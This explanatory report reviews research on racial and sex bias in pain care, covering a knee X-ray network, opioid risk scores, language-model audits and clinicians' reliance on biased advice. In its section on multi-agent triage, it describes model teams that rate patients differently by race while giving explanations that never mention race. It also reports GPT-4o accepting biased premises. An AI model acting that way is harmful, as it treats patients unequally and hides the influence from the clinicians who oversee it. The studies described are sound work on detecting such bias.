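Pierson's team used X-rays of 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The patients had answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it. The answers gave a score from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning more pain. Black patients' scores averaged 10.6 points lower than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white.

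The team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 of the patients. Its main task was to predict each patient's own pain score from the image alone, without the patient's race, sex or age. It also learned to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other visible features, which the team hoped would steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. The team then tested it on the other 1,295 patients.

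To see how much of the racial gap each reading of the X-rays could explain, the team fitted this equation:

$$\text{pain score} = a + b \times \text{Black} + c \times \text{severity}$$

"Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The size of *b* is the racial gap in pain scores between patients whose knees look equally bad. "Severity" is either the radiologist's grade, converted to the same scale as the pain score, or the network's prediction.

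| Measure of severity | Racial gap that remains | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% (95% confidence interval 3–16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% (33–56%) |

For the network, the share is (10.6 − 6.1) ÷ 10.6, or 43% when calculated from the unrounded figures. The network also explained more of the pain gap between poorer and richer patients than the radiologists' grades did (32% versus 16%), and more of the gap between patients with and without a college degree (30% versus 8%).

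The X-rays therefore contained information about Black patients' pain that the standard grades left out. As a check, the team trained the same kind of network to predict the radiologists' grades, and it reproduced them closely. If the developers had stopped there, their model would have predicted the grades accurately but missed the same information about pain.

In the knee study, the choice of patients affected the results as well as the choice of label. When Pierson's team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups averaged 4.9 times as much. A presentation on the study, published by the National Academies, includes the conclusion "Choice of label dictates outcome", which is therefore a little too strong.

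### Who would get a new knee?

If doctors used the network's predictions, more Black patients might qualify for knee replacement. Official guidelines require only that an X-ray show some damage, but in practice patients with worse grades are more likely to get the operation. Pierson's team simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies if the patient has severe pain and the radiologist's grade is at least 3. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified, compared with 22% when the team used the network's prediction instead of the grade.

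The team kept the total number of knees rated as severely damaged the same under the new rule, which moved some knees up the ranking and others down. Even so, the share of Black patients' knees that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

Black patients in the study had lower odds of having had knee surgery than other patients (odds ratio 0.78) and higher odds of taking opioids (2.17). In emergency departments, by contrast, Black patients usually get fewer opioids. Doctors may be giving opioids to patients they don't consider for surgery, although Black patients were also in more pain. Fairer treatment decisions could mean fewer opioids for these patients.

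The study doesn't show that the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The network predicts how much a knee hurts now, not how much surgery would relieve the pain. The radiologists' grades have a similar weakness, since no trial had specifically shown that the benefit of surgery depends on how the knee looks on an X-ray. The team also had no data on how surgeons make their decisions. To find out whether the additional patients would benefit, researchers would need to follow patients whom the two rules rank differently and compare their pain with and without surgery, ideally in a randomised trial.

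### Beer, beans and X-rays

Nobody knows which features of the X-rays the network uses. The team could show which regions of an image affected a prediction, mostly those around the joint, but not what the network detected there.

The network may be relying partly on clues unrelated to knee damage. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes an experiment with X-rays from the same research project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Researchers trained models to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the models were surprisingly accurate. Knee anatomy doesn't show whether someone avoids these foods, so the models must have used other clues, such as differences between X-ray machines or clinics. When the researchers tried to remove one clue, the models tended to use another.

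Clinics are a particular concern because their patients differ. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that a model could use a shortcut such as recognising the clinic to predict patients' outcomes. If one clinic treats more Black patients and more patients in severe pain, a network that recognises its X-rays could explain some of the racial gap without detecting any damage.

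Pierson's team had checked for this by training networks on four of the project's five sites and testing them on the fifth. On average, these networks still explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grades. Recognising clinics therefore can't account for most of the result, though it may account for some, since the figure fell from 43%. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did among people of similar body weight, so it wasn't merely detecting heavier patients. But all five sites belonged to one research project, and the team called for tests on independent groups of patients.

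The network also predicts any one person's pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades, so a doctor who used it to overrule a patient's own rating would be wrong much of the time.

### From prescription records to a risk score

Opioid risk scores predict a patient's risk of harm from drugs, not their level of pain. One of the most widely used American systems is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health. It draws on prescription drug monitoring programmes, state databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* reports that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it.

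NarxCare produces two kinds of score. Narx Scores summarise a patient's recent use of opioids, sedatives and stimulants. The software compares the patient's number of prescribers, number of pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions with those of other people in the state database, and converts each into a value from 0 to 99. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) gives an example of a patient with values of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. Opioid dose counts three times and overlaps count twice:

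$$\frac{77 + 61 + (3 \times 84) + 0 + (2 \times 57)}{8} = 63$$

The software then adds a last digit for the number of active prescriptions. This patient has two, so the opioid score is 632.

A Narx Score has no training label. It measures how unusual a patient's prescriptions are, which can have innocent causes. Bamboo Health describes a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year and scored 671. The company notes that such a patient may attend a clinic with many doctors or rely on emergency departments because of poor access to care.

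The effect on Black patients' scores is hard to predict. Those who lack a regular doctor may see more prescribers, which raises their scores. But half of the score depends on dose, and Black patients get lower opioid doses than white patients in most American health systems, which lowers their scores.

The second kind of score, the Overdose Risk Score, does have a training label, which is accidental death from an overdose. Bamboo Health used more than 5,000 such deaths in a Midwestern state from 2013 to 2016, and compared those people's prescriptions with those of 500,000 people of matching age and sex who did not die of an overdose. The resulting model has nine inputs, of which the most important is the total opioid dose over the past year. (The company's website now lists ten.)

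An overdose death is a more objective label than a prescription because it depends less on what a doctor thought of the patient. But it doesn't measure pain, so if a doctor refuses a prescription because of a high overdose risk score and the patient spends months in pain, the harm isn't recorded in the training data. The total dose also includes drugs that treat opioid addiction, so a patient who starts treatment may get a higher score. Bamboo Health tells clinicians to watch for this.

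The score can also affect decisions that have little to do with overdoses. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100* links higher scores to worse results after hip replacement. If surgeons used the score to choose patients, someone who took opioids because nobody had offered them an operation could look like a poor candidate for one.

### Does the overdose score work?

The Overdose Risk Score did much worse when Bamboo Health tested it on people from another state between 2017 and 2023. The last row of the table is calculated from the company's other figures.

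| Measure | Original data | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| People who died whom the score flagged | 57% | 63% |
| Survivors whom the score did not flag | 81% | 41% |
| Flagged people who died, as published | 75% | 52% |
| Flagged people who died, using the actual numbers of deaths and survivors | about 3% | about 1% |

In the later test, the score flagged 63% of the people who died but also 59% of those who didn't. Flagging 59% of people at random would have been almost as good.

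The published figures of 75% and 52% are misleading because they fit the rest of the table only if half of the people had died. The later test included about 400 people who died and 32,000 who didn't. The score would have flagged about 250 of those who died and 19,000 of those who didn't, so about 1 in 75 flagged people died.

Very high scores are somewhat informative. In the later test, about 4% of people with scores of 600 or more died, compared with 1% of those with scores below 200. But more than half of the deaths were among people with scores below 200. Bamboo Health explains that illegal opioids, which do not appear in prescription databases, had become a much larger cause of overdose deaths by then. It also reports that a newer version of the score performs better.

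In 2023, the company called the score an indicator of the likelihood of an accidental overdose death, but it now says on its website that the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die this way. The new description is hard to reconcile with how the company built the model, but it describes the later results fairly.

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild Bamboo Health's opioid risk score from its published description, using California's prescription database and a national database of insurance claims. Depending on the model, 1% to 32% of the people flagged had the predicted outcome, far below the 75% that Bamboo Health reported. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data.

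A simpler explanation is how often the outcome occurred, which was in about 1% of patients in the California data and about 11% in the insurance data. A model that performed as well as Bamboo Health reported for its original data would be right about roughly 3% of the people it flagged in the California data and 27% in the insurance data. The rebuilt models may therefore be about as good as the original, but the comparison is rough because they predicted different outcomes.

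Wang's California models also had their own label problem. The database doesn't record addiction, so the researchers used receipt of addiction medication as the label. That label depends on who can get treatment, and the database may miss methadone from specialised clinics.

Most models that predict overdoses raise many false alarms because overdoses are rare. *Integrating human services and criminal justice data with claims data* describes a model for people on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. Of the 65 people who overdosed, the model had placed 45 in the top tenth for risk, which is much better than chance. Yet even in the top 1%, only 1.33% overdosed in the following month. A score like this could help decide whom to offer naloxone, which reverses overdoses and does little harm if nobody needs it. It is a poor reason to refuse pain relief, since almost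 none of the people refused would have overdosed.

Developers can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer people, but then they miss more of those at risk. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* reports that a score from the medical-records company Epic flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who had an overdose or an addiction diagnosis.

### Points for childhood abuse

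The Opioid Risk Tool is an older questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. It covers age, mental illness, personal and family histories of drug or alcohol abuse, and sexual abuse before adolescence. According to *Evaluating the Risk of Prescription Opioid Misuse among Adult Emergency Department Patients*, total scores range from 0 to 26, where 0–3 is low risk, 4–7 is moderate and 8 or more is high.

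Some answers are scored differently for men and women. A history of childhood sexual abuse adds three points for a woman and none for a man. Suppose a woman and a man are both 30, have depression and were sexually abused as children. Each gets one point for age and one for depression. The woman scores 5, which is moderate risk, and the man scores 2, which is low risk.

Giving women and men different points for a history of abuse could be justified if abuse predicted opioid misuse in women but not in men. But a woman who answers honestly about abuse may find it harder to get pain relief because someone else harmed her. That also gives patients a reason to hide the abuse, which makes the tool less accurate.

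The tool's accuracy varies greatly between studies. *A systematic review of assessment approaches to predict opioid misuse* cites estimates that it identifies 20% to 99% of people who misuse opioids and correctly rules out 16% to 88% of those who don't. At the low end of both ranges, it would be worse than guessing.

Researchers have since shortened the tool to nine questions worth one point each, with a score of 3 or more counting as high risk. The topics that *The effect of a Life Care Specialist on pain management* lists for the revised tool no longer include sexual abuse. Equal points make scoring simpler but don't guarantee accuracy. In *Opioid use disorder in two samples of the Lebanese population*, the revised tool classed 14.5% of people as at risk, while another questionnaire classed 6.54%. Neither gives a diagnosis, so it isn't clear which was more accurate.

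### Are the scores equally accurate for everyone?

In response to concerns about bias, Bamboo Health says that its scores do not use race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method, and that NarxCare has never contained criminal records or medical claims. But DC Health's *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) advertised risk scores that "may include" both. The sheet may have described an option that no customer used. Criminal records would have been a serious concern because they reflect whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes.

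Leaving race and sex out of a score doesn't show that it is equally accurate for Black and white patients, or for men and women. The Overdose Risk Score gives a man and a woman with identical prescriptions the same score. If men with those prescriptions are more likely to die than women, the score will be too low for men or too high for women.

McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found no public test of the Overdose Risk Score's accuracy in different groups of patients, and no study of whether using it prevents overdoses or harms patients. The public studies of its accuracy covered small groups in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, where it did about as well as simple warning signs. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022) promotes a study of 1,523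 pharmacy customers in Ohio and Indiana, which tested Narx Scores as a way to screen for addiction and did not test the Overdose Risk Score.

Researchers have more thoroughly studied a rival system, STORM, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict overdoses and suicide-related events. Its developers tested it on more than 1.1 million patients, and researchers have run randomised studies of its effects on care. McElfresh and colleagues report that STORM's predictions are less accurate for veterans who are older, non-white or female. The model may overstate these patients' risk, which could deprive them of pain relief, or understate it, which could leave them without help to prevent an overdose.

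## Do language models assess pain differently by race or sex?

In tests on short written cases, recent language models give nearly the same pain ratings to patients of different races and sexes. The evidence on opioids is less precise. Some studies have found bias in the advice that models write and in how they rank emergency patients, though not always in the direction that hospital records would suggest.

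A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from large amounts of text rather than from one recorded quantity, such as prescriptions or costs. Because it has no single label for pain that researchers could check for bias, they have to test its answers.

### One kidney stone, eight patients

Researchers usually test this with a counterfactual audit, in which they change only the patient's stated or implied race or sex and check whether the model's output changes. The method is like a vignette study with a language model in place of clinicians.

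One case in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a patient with three hours of sudden pain in the left side. The patient has vomited twice, is pacing and grimacing, and has blood in the urine, which suggests a kidney stone. The researchers told each model to act as an emergency physician, rate the pain from 0 to 10, and choose between no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid and a strong opioid. In one version, the patient is "a 38-year-old Black woman". Seven other versions change only the words "Black woman", so the eight versions cover four races and both sexes.

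A doctor who read all eight versions would soon guess the study's purpose, but a model processes each version without access to the others, so researchers can repeat the question as often as their budget allows.

But models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when the same question is asked again unchanged. These are the figures for gemma3 12B, a Google model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computer, across six cases:

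| What differed between the two questions | Pairs in which the strong-opioid decision changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the noise floor) | 17.9% |
| The patient's race, sex or both | 19.3% |

The opioid decision changes almost one time in five when the patient's identity changes (second row), but it changes almost as often when the patient stays the same. An auditor who had only the second row might therefore overstate the effect of identity. Young and Matthews reduced the noise by giving both versions the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, and the decision then changed in only 5.7% of pairs.

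A model can be biased even if changing the patient's race or sex changes its answers no more often than repeating the same question does. Suppose that 18 of 100 decisions change when the question is repeated, nine towards a strong opioid and nine away from one. If 18 also change when the patient is described as Black instead of white, but all 18 go from a strong opioid to something weaker, the model is treating Black patients worse. Researchers therefore need to compare the direction of the changes as well as their number.

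### The early audits

In *Q-Pain*, Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) tested two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on 50 cases in which a doctor should offer an opioid. They varied the patient's race, sex and name. They measured the probability each model gave to answering "No", which avoids the random variation from sampling answers.

GPT-3's average probability of refusing treatment was 26.6% for Black women, the highest of the eight groups, and 24.8% for white men, the lowest. The difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the probability never reached 50%, so GPT-3 would have treated every patient if it had always given its most likely answer.

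In GPT-2, most of the clear differences instead put Asian men at a disadvantage. If both models had simply learned the disparities in American medicine from their training text, we would expect Black patients to do worst in both.

In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) repeated Hoffman's experiment on false beliefs with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They created an artificial "twin" of each of the 222 original trainees by giving the models that trainee's age, sex and training level. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4.

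Neither the models nor the trainees rated Black and white patients' pain significantly differently overall. But Black patients were less likely to get a high rating where false beliefs were more common (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). This estimate is weak evidence about the models because it combines their answers with those of the trainees, which had already shown such a link.

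Young and Matthews describe another audit, published in 2025 by a separate team under Cameron Young. That team gave GPT-4 and Gemini a total of 480 versions each, based on 40 real hospital cases of abdominal, back, head, and muscle or joint pain. Race and sex did not affect the pain ratings or the choice and dose of opioid, although the two models differed from each other. The team did not report a noise floor or the smallest difference it could have detected, so it might have missed a modest bias.

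### 58,080 answers

Young and Matthews tried to fill those gaps. In November 2026, they collected 58,080 answers from 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several that anyone can download. They ran some models in more than one way, for example with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out its working before it answers, so they tested 24 configurations in all. They used the 50 cases from Q-Pain and six of their own, which no clinician had reviewed.

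In a pilot with four of the models, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two models copied it every time, and the others copied it in 83% and 61% of answers. Young and Matthews then removed the ratings, because copied ratings couldn't be used to detect bias. Copying the patient's rating could be good practice in a real hospital, but the model would also copy a score that a nurse had recorded too low.

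Without those ratings, the models still gave all groups nearly the same scores. Of 1,386 comparisons between white men and another group, only 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. About 69 would fall below 0.05 by chance if the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, though this benchmark is rough because the comparisons share the same answers about white men. Pain ratings did not differ consistently between women and men.

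Six differences remained statistically significant under a milder correction applied to one model at a time, and all of them favoured Black patients. Four were higher pain ratings, by at most 0.17 points out of 10. The other two came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on, which offered an opioid to about 94% of Black men and 84% of white men, with a similar gap for Black women. These gaps are larger than the eight-point gap in favour of white patients in American emergency departments. But when names replaced the explicit labels, no group in this model differed from white men by more than five points.

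The researchers also checked how large a gap their data could rule out. For pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioids were weaker:

| Decision | Gap of more than 10 points ruled out | Gap of more than 5 points ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 229 of 238 comparisons | 170 of 238 |
| Choose the high dose | 222 of 238 | 118 of 238 |

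A model's gap could therefore be as large as the one in American emergency departments and this study might not detect it. The study's own six cases are even less informative, since they can't rule out gaps of about 20 points for the four models in the first stage.

The Q-Pain cases may also be too easy to reveal disparities. All 50 call for an opioid, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to white men at least 95% of the time. Human disparities tend to be larger when the evidence is ambiguous, so a fairer test would include more cases where doctors could reasonably disagree.

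### Greg Baker's lower score

An explicit label such as "Black woman" might make a model respond more cautiously, since developers train models to avoid offensive answers. Young and Matthews therefore also ran the cases with only a name to suggest the patient's race. They expected lower pain ratings for Black and Hispanic names but didn't find them. Black patients got higher average ratings than white patients in 15 of 17 configurations with labels and 12 of 17 with names, but the typical difference was only two or three hundredths of a point.

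The names did produce one misleading pattern. In the six-case test, gemma3 12B rated white men slightly lower than all seven other groups. Each group had two names, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the white men's names, "Greg Baker". It averaged 7.67, the lowest of the 16 names, while the other, "Todd Walsh", averaged a typical 7.77. If the audit had used only "Greg Baker" for white men, it would have seemed to show a bias against them. The gap between the two names could be noise, but it shows why one name cannot represent a whole group.

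### The choice of model matters more

Recommendations differed much more between models than between patients. The table shows what some models recommended for the same explicitly labeled white male patients in the Q-Pain cases.

| Model | Offered an opioid | Chose the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| gemma3 12B, on a local computer | 74% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, through an online service | 76% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 97% | 11% |
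| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% |
| llama3.2 3B | 99% | 93% |

In some of these cases, the high dose is twice the low one. Logé and colleagues designed the cases to make either dose acceptable, so these figures don't show which model is best. But a patient's treatment could depend heavily on which model the hospital uses.

The first two rows show the same model. The local copy stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, but the two copies also ran on different software, so the cause of the difference in dose is unclear. DeepSeek's model offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often with reasoning on.

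These differences could create a racial disparity without any model responding to race, if hospitals with more Black patients tended to use a model that recommends lower doses.

### The same "yes" in different words

A model can make the same decision for two patients but describe them differently. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) had three physicians grade answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in July 2024. One hundred questions contained biased premises, such as the idea that Black patients need fewer opioids because they have a higher pain threshold. Another set had 84 pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis.

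The physicians found bias in 33% of their gradings for the leading questions and 26% for the pairs. GPT-4o's most common fault on the leading questions was accepting the premise. For example, it recommended specialist care for patients over 85 with cancer pain, but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing.

One of the pairs is about whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain. GPT-4o recommended them for both the white and the Hispanic patient. For the Hispanic patient, it added advice about cultural factors and fears of addiction, and all three physicians judged the pair to be biased. An audit that recorded only the decision would have missed this difference. It is less clear which patient would get more relief, because GPT-4o advised the doctor to consider any history of substance use disorders only for the white patient.

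A majority of the physicians found bias in 15% of the pairs, but at least one physician found it in 57%, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many physicians must agree. They agreed little more than chance would predict. Some of the differences they saw as bias may also have been chance variation in wording. GPT-4o's wording varied even when the researchers repeated a question, and the physicians did not grade pairs of answers to identical questions for comparison.

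### "17 visits in the past 12 months"

Other details in a patient's record may affect a model more than race does. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a summary from UT Southwestern, the researchers' own medical centre, describes a study of emergency records from two American hospitals. The researchers paired patients whose conditions looked similarly severe at first and asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to get worse. The models did much better than chance.

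The team then added details that can carry a stigma. For example, a record might mention "17 visits in the past 12 months" instead of describing an established patient with several chronic conditions. Frequent visits and past psychiatric emergencies were among the details most likely to make the models give lower priority to the patient who later deteriorated. Because the researchers knew what happened to the patients, they could show that these changes in priority were mistakes, which most audits cannot do.

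According to Young and Matthews, the same study found no harmful shift from race, language or insurance status. But stigmatising details could produce a racial gap if they appear more often in Black patients' records, as diagnoses of drug abuse did in the Milwaukee opioid study. An audit that changes only the patient's race would miss this effect.

### Five models in a meeting

Developers are starting to combine several copies of a model into a team that discusses a case before deciding. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether such discussion corrects individual errors, using five downloadable models and 120 real emergency cases. For each model, five copies judged each case, read some or all of the others' answers over two rounds and passed their final views to a sixth copy, which made the decision. The researchers tried four arrangements of who could read whose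 answers.

In one case, a 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. When the text described him as white, all five copies of the model rated him level 3 on a five-level scale where 1 is the most urgent. When it described him as Black, three rated him level 2 and two rated him level 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2, so all five rated him as more urgent when he was described as Black than when he was described as white.

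All 20 combinations of model and arrangement gave Black patients more urgent care than white patients on average. The largest gap was 0.069 of an urgency level. In that combination, the Black version of the case received the more urgent rating in 35 of 360 pairs and the white version in 10. Random differences should split about evenly, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the 360 pairs come from only 120 cases, each run three times, and Wang and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. Hispanic and Asian patients also got slightly more urgent care than white patients in nearly every combination.

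The teams also recommended slightly stronger painkillers for Black patients, by at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (strong opioid). That is equivalent to moving fewer than two patients in 100 up one step. The researchers tested for sex differences in only one model, and its teams' final decisions showed no disparity.

The study is therefore evidence that race affects the models' decisions, but not that they copy the undertreatment of Black patients. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect is still harmful, because emergency departments have limited resources and urgency should depend on need. That is right in principle, but in this test the models tended to judge patients less urgent than the hospital had, and four of the five gave answers about Black patients that were slightly closer to the hospital's.

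"Laundering" refers to how hard the difference is to see. The researchers asked two of the models to explain their answers and collected 1,983 explanations from pairs of cases in which the team's decision differed by race. None mentioned race, so a doctor who read them could not notice the problem without seeing both versions of the case.

Telling the final copy to ignore race barely changed the gap. Hiding the patient's race from that copy alone also had little effect, because the earlier answers already reflected it. Telling every copy to set stereotypes aside made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case at the start eliminates the gap by design, and it had little effect on accuracy. But other details in real records can still suggest a patient's race.

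### Why do the results differ?

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested different things.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Who did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logé and colleagues, GPT-3 | Race, sex and name | Probability of refusing an opioid | Mainly women from minorities |
| Young and Matthews | Race and sex, or name | Pain rating, opioid and dose | No consistent group; the few clearer differences favoured Black patients |
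| Akhras and colleagues | Ethnicity, age or diagnosis | Bias in written answers, as judged by physicians | Minority patients, older patients and those with illnesses other than cancer |
| UT Southwestern | Stigmatising details | Which patient should go first | Patients with those details |
| Wang and colleagues | Race or sex | Urgency and treatment | White patients, slightly |

The form of the answer limits what an audit can find. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* quotes a longer answer from one model, which included the claim that people of African descent may respond differently to opioids because of genetic variation. An audit that collected only scores from 0 to 10 would miss such a claim. But a biased sentence does not necessarily change the treatment, so audits of written answers and audits of scores cannot replace each other.

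The influence of race or sex also depends on the task. In Young and Matthews's audit, the medical details explained at least 79% of the variation in each model's pain ratings for the Q-Pain cases, which left little room for race or sex to have an effect. When a model decides which of two similar patients goes first, a small influence can change the result. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review covering medicine more broadly, found mixed results. For example, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for underrepresented racial groups in one study, while other studies of different tasks found little or no racial bias.

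Most of these tests described each patient in a few sentences. A real record can also include an address, insurance details, quotes from the patient and years of other clinicians' opinions, all of which may influence a model's answer. Young and Matthews did not test the effect of these details or of a patient's dialect.

The two Q-Pain studies can't establish that newer models are less biased than GPT-3, though developers' efforts to train models to avoid prejudice make this plausible. GPT-3's largest gap was 1.8 percentage points in the probability of refusing treatment. Young and Matthews instead measured models' actual answers, with too little precision to rule out a gap that small in most models.

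Their panel included some recent models, such as Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, but not the most capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered by then. From those companies' paid services, it included only smaller or older models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

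## How do decision-support tools and charts change what clinicians do?

Clinicians make worse decisions when software gives them biased advice, and explaining the advice doesn't seem to help much. Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems other than pain relief, and the main experiments on charts tested members of the public. Hospitals have more experience with standard pain protocols, which can speed up treatment or reduce opioid use but have not reliably narrowed racial gaps.

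### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. A nurse might accept a pain score of 3 from software when the patient is clearly in severe pain, or fail to check on someone because no alert appeared. Deb and Rodman warned that automation bias could spread language models' errors about race, but they tested the models without clinicians using them.

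*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) argues that medicine may be especially vulnerable to this bias because people trust algorithms with objective, analytical tasks such as diagnosis. Clinicians might trust software less about pain, which is subjective, but they also have no scan or blood test that would reveal the software's mistakes.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of biased advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing problems, along with chest X-rays, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia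 in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without any advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the advice changed that.

| Advice | Without a heatmap | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

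Without heatmaps, the harm from biased advice was about four times the benefit from standard advice. If more than about one in five predictions were this biased, clinicians would do better without the software (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%). A real model's bias might be weaker, but it might also be harder to spot.

Clinicians were only 2.3 points more accurate when the biased models came with heatmaps, a difference that could be due to chance. The heatmaps should have made the bias easier to spot. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a summary from the researchers' university. Heatmaps may not add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy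 rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

### An instruction or a flag?

The wording of biased advice may affect how much harm it does. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Participants chose between sending medical help and sending the police, and were told to send the police only if they thought he might turn violent.

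Some participants got advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend police help more often for Black or Muslim men. One group received an instruction to request police help, while another received only a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

Clinicians who got no advice were no more likely to call the police for Black men than for white men (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.17). With biased instructions, the odds ratio was 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25), and with biased flags it was 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65). Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment, but the difference between the odds ratios for instructions and flags could be due to chance.

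The evidence is clearer that wording affects whether clinicians follow the advice at all. A biased instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no clear effect (0.87). Flags may also make clinicians less likely to follow good advice, since the odds ratios with an unbiased model were 2.74 for instructions and 1.57 for flags.

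In pain care, a tool might give an instruction, such as "give codeine", or a flag, such as "pain score of 7 or more for an hour". *Owning Decisions* (2024) points out that flags aren't neutral, because they can favour certain goals and values. For example, the label "high risk of opioid misuse" makes a doctor more likely to refuse morphine, even though it doesn't tell them to.

### GPT-4 and chest pain

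Clinicians might also accept the same good advice more readily for some patients than for others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing possible heart trouble. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman performing the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk, referral and treatment, and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4.

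| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Both groups improved by about 18 points, so the physicians seem to have used the advice equally for both patients. With only 25 physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

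The physicians did better with the Black woman even before they used GPT-4, and using it did not close the gap. An earlier study using the same case had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them.

Every physician in the trial saw the same prepared answer to the first two questions, whatever the patient's race or sex, so the trial did not test biased advice. It also did not test pain relief, since the decisions were about things like aspirin and referral to an emergency department. The advice can change when the company updates the model. When the researchers tried the case again in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

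### Tools for pain itself

Trials of decision support for pain have mostly tested whether care improves overall. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026) includes one by Granviken and colleagues on muscle and joint pain, in which clinicians with the tool used more types of treatment over about nine months. This does not necessarily mean that patients got more relief.

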